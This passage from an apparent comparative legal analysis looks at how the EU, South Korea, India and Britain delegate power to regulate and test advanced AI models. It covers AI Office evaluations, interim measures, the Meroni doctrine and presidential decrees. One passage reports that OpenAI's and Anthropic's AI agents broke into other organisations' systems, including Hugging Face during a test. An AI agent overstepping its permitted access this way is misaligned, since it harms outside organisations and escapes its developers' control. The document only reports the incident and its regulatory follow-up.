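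The Commission may use an implementing act to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. Martin Ebers, a law professor, warned in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that approving the third draft would exceed this power. Under the draft, developers of the riskiest models had to obtain an outside assessment before release, but the Act requires only adversarial testing, which developers may do themselves. Ebers thought that the outside assessment might be a reasonable requirement but that only the legislature could add it.

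The code's defenders can reply that a company may meet the Act's duties without following the code. The Act lets developers use a code only to help demonstrate compliance, whereas Ebers assumed that following an approved code would create a presumption of compliance, as an official technical standard does. The final code also allows exceptions to outside evaluation, for example when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

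Companies still have reasons to sign the code. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other developers to expect more requests for information. This approach resembles OSHA's workplace-safety programme, which pressed American employers to do more than the law required. However, the AI Act already requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models, so the comparison is closest where the code goes beyond the Act, as Ebers believed the draft did on outside assessments.

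According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission endorsed the final code on 1 August 2025 in a formal opinion that left it non-binding. The Commission does not appear to have used an implementing act to give the code general validity, so Ebers's objection remains untested. A developer would have a stronger case if the Commission gave the code general validity and then refused to accept any other way of complying.

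### What can the AI Office require now?

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and mostly acts through the AI Office. The office can demand documents and information from developers. It can also evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge whether the developer is complying if that information isn't enough. The Commission's *Article 92* requires developers to provide access to the model for these evaluations.

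The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them and to let officials test them too. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act doesn't give American officials the power to require either. But the AI Act doesn't generally require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

The Act required the European Commission to set the procedure for evaluations and fines by implementing act, and the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* on 20 July 2026. Under the regulation, officials can ask for at least as much access to a model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal how officials are testing the model.

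This detail looks lawful because the Act already allows access through "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The regulation also lets the Commission use outside experts, who must be independent of the developer and keep its secrets. The developer can object to their appointment.

After an evaluation, the European Commission can ask an AI developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act also lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". These requests have legal force because, under *Article 101*, ignoring one can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

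Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company what it thinks went wrong and give it at least 21 days to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

#### Did the Commission give itself an extra power?

One clause of the implementing regulation may exceed the powers the Act gives the Commission. It lets the Commission order "interim measures" in an emergency, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings, if the developer appears to have broken the Act. The Act's articles on evaluations, requested measures and fines don't mention interim measures. Lawmakers did write this power into the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

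A developer could argue that the Commission has supplemented the AI Act, which an implementing act may not do. The Commission could answer that it may already ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do this quickly. This is plausible, particularly because an order under the regulation requires urgency and apparent lawbreaking, while under the Act a restriction need only be necessary and appropriate. But the Act provides for a "request" and the regulation for an "order", and it isn't clear that the Commission could fine a company for breaking an interim order unless that order also counted as a request under the Act.

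No court appears to have considered the clause. The normal deadline for a direct challenge to the regulation passed in October 2026, but a developer that received an interim order could still argue that the clause it was based on was invalid.

#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

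OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied.

The office would likely have difficulty applying the Act to the Hugging Face break-in, because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market and OpenAI's agents broke in during a test of an unreleased model. The office could argue that a company that sells a model in the EU must also manage the risks it created while developing that model, but this would be less convincing if the company never released the model.

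The office may also struggle to use all its powers. Christoph reports that its unit for models with systemic risk is small, and cites a recommendation to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But a panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission set up under a separate implementing act in 2025, helps the office.

### What may the EU give to a specialist agency?

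The AI Office is part of the European Commission. If lawmakers moved its powers to an independent agency, they would have to follow the Meroni doctrine, which limits the powers EU institutions may delegate to other bodies. The doctrine comes from a 1950s dispute over scrap metal. The High Authority, a predecessor of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to even out the price of scrap, and Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, refused to pay.

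In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled for Meroni, holding that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it supervised their use, but not wide discretion, because that would let someone else make economic policy. Lawyers later applied this doctrine to public agencies too. In *Romano* (1981), the court held that a committee of officials dealing with social security could not adopt acts with the force of law.

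The court relaxed these limits in a 2014 case about short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). After the financial crisis, the EU let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict short selling in emergencies. The United Kingdom, then an EU member, argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion and let it make law. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) quotes an adviser to the court on the danger of agencies becoming "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

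The UK lost its challenge to ESMA's powers over short selling. ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consider whether its action would significantly reduce the threat or help national authorities monitor it, and whether it would harm the markets. It could only make investors disclose their short positions, or ban or restrict short sales. The court found these powers "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review", according to WLR Daily's *United Kingdom v European Parliament and another* (2014). *Romano* did not rule out giving ESMA these powers, because the treaties now let courts review agencies' acts. The court also held that Articles 290 and 291 weren't the only ways to delegate power.

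Lawmakers could therefore give an independent AI agency real power if they defined that power tightly. For example, they might let the agency suspend a model for three months if the model had helped attackers in several countries and national authorities had failed to respond. A power to withdraw any model the agency considered unsafe would be much harder to defend. The present arrangement mostly avoids this problem because outside experts may test a model or warn the AI Office about it, but only the Commission can restrict it or fine the developer.

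### South Korea leaves the threshold to the president

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of very powerful AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must send the results to the science ministry. These duties depend on the amount of computing used in training, but the Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree.

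The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It also requires the system to use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, officials reportedly knew of no model in the world that met all three conditions.

The decree also decides which foreign AI companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. A company needs one if it meets any of these thresholds:

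- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million)
- an average of at least 1 million Korean users a day.

Article 75 of South Korea's constitution lets the president issue decrees on matters that a statute has delegated "with the scope specifically defined". The Constitutional Court reads this as a ban on blanket delegation, and asks whether people could predict the outline of a decree from the statute as a whole. It gives lawmakers more freedom to delegate on technical subjects that change quickly, and less when a rule restricts basic rights or leads to punishment.

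A developer could object that the AI Basic Act does not indicate whether the threshold should be 10²³ or 10²⁷ operations. The government could answer that lawmakers chose the measure and set out the duties, and that any number fixed in the Act would soon be out of date. The government would probably win. The stakes are also limited, since a developer that ignores an order to comply faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

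The decree's extra conditions narrow the duty, so developers have little reason to challenge them. Someone who thought the decree was too lenient might find it hard to bring a case. If a suitable case arose, the ordinary courts could decide whether the decree was lawful, with final review by the Supreme Court. The Constitutional Court would decide whether the Act itself had delegated too much.

### India asked for permission without making a rule

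In an advisory on 1 March 2024, India's information technology ministry told online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in India, and to report on their compliance within 15 days. A minister soon said the advisory was aimed at large platforms and that start-ups didn't need permission.

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission and reporting requirements. Platforms still had to label models that might be unreliable. Critics had complained that the first version would delay new products and that nobody could tell which models counted as under-tested.

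The first advisory also had a weak legal basis. The Information Technology Act 2000 lets the government make rules but requires it to publish them in the official gazette and put them before Parliament. The ministry did neither with the advisory. It relied on existing rules that require platforms to take care over what users post, but those rules did not cover licensing AI models.

The government's best argument was that platforms can lose their legal protection for users' posts if they don't take proper care, and that the advisory explained what proper care meant. That argument might justify a request for labels, but it could hardly justify a licensing system. The ministry withdrew the requirement before any court ruled on it.

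A formal rule can also fail a legal challenge. In April 2023 India's government amended its rules for online platforms so that a government unit could identify "fake or false or misleading" information about the central government's business. Platforms that left such posts up risked losing their legal protection. The political satirist Kunal Kamra and several media groups challenged the rule.

Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed in January 2024, so a third heard the case. On 20 September 2024 he ruled against the government. He found that the rule went beyond the Information Technology Act and violated the constitutional rights to equality, free speech and freedom to practise a profession. He also found that the words "fake or false or misleading" were too vague and that the rule let the government judge claims about itself. The court struck down the rule later that month.

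An AI testing rule might not raise the same concerns about speech, but the decision shows that a rule needs support in the parent act as well as proper publication. It also suggests that an Indian court would be wary of a rule that let officials block "unreliable" models without defining the word. In February 2026 the ministry used its formal rule-making power to require platforms to label AI-generated media. This requirement was easier to connect to the parent act because platforms already had a duty to take care over what they carried.

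### Britain lets Parliament delegate freely

The UK Parliament can give ministers as much rule-making power as it likes, including power to amend Acts of Parliament. Courts cannot strike down an Act for delegating too much power, but they can cancel regulations that go beyond the powers the Act gives the minister.

In a recent example, police could restrict a march that might cause "serious disruption", and an Act of Parliament let ministers define that phrase by regulation. In 2023 the home secretary defined it to include disruption that was "more than minor". The campaign group Liberty sued, and the High Court struck down the definition in 2024. The Court of Appeal agreed the following year, because a power to explain the word "serious" didn't include a power to give it a much weaker meaning. The House of Commons and the House of Lords had both allowed the regulations to pass, but their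 approval couldn't make up for the lack of power in the Act.

If Parliament let a minister make testing rules for AI models posing "serious risks", then by the same reasoning the minister could not apply those rules to models posing trivial risks. Parliament could avoid this limit by wording the power more broadly. Committees of MPs and peers often object to very broad powers, but they can only advise.

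Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, evaluates leading models, some of them before release, under voluntary arrangements. It has no statutory power to make a developer hand over a model. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require online services to provide information and show how their systems perform in tests. This covers some chatbots, including those that search the web. But Ofcom's role under the Act is to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material, which leaves out many of the risks the institute studies.

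In July 2024 the government said it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models. It appears not to have introduced a bill as of early December 2026, so developers can still refuse the institute's requests without breaking any law.

### Who decides, and who checks?

| | Who must decide the essential policy? | Who can review or block the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress, though an intelligible principle is enough | Federal courts, or Congress through a joint resolution |
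| European Union | Parliament and the Council | The Court of Justice, and for delegated acts also Parliament or the Council |
| South Korea | The National Assembly, clearly enough to make the decree's outline predictable | Ordinary courts for the decree, and the Constitutional Court for the Act |
| India | Parliament, which may not delegate essential legislative functions | The High Courts and the Supreme Court, or Parliament |
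| United Kingdom | Parliament may decide it or leave it to ministers | Courts check that the rule is within the Act, and Parliament can usually reject it |

Suppose each government wanted to ban the release of advanced models until officials had tested them. The Commission couldn't add that ban to the AI Act by delegated act, because deciding whether developers need permission is an essential choice. South Korea's president couldn't impose it by decree, because Article 32 requires developers to assess their own systems. An Indian ministry would need much clearer authority than it had in March 2024. British ministers have no suitable power today, but Parliament could give them one in a single clause, leaving the tests, thresholds and penalties to regulations.
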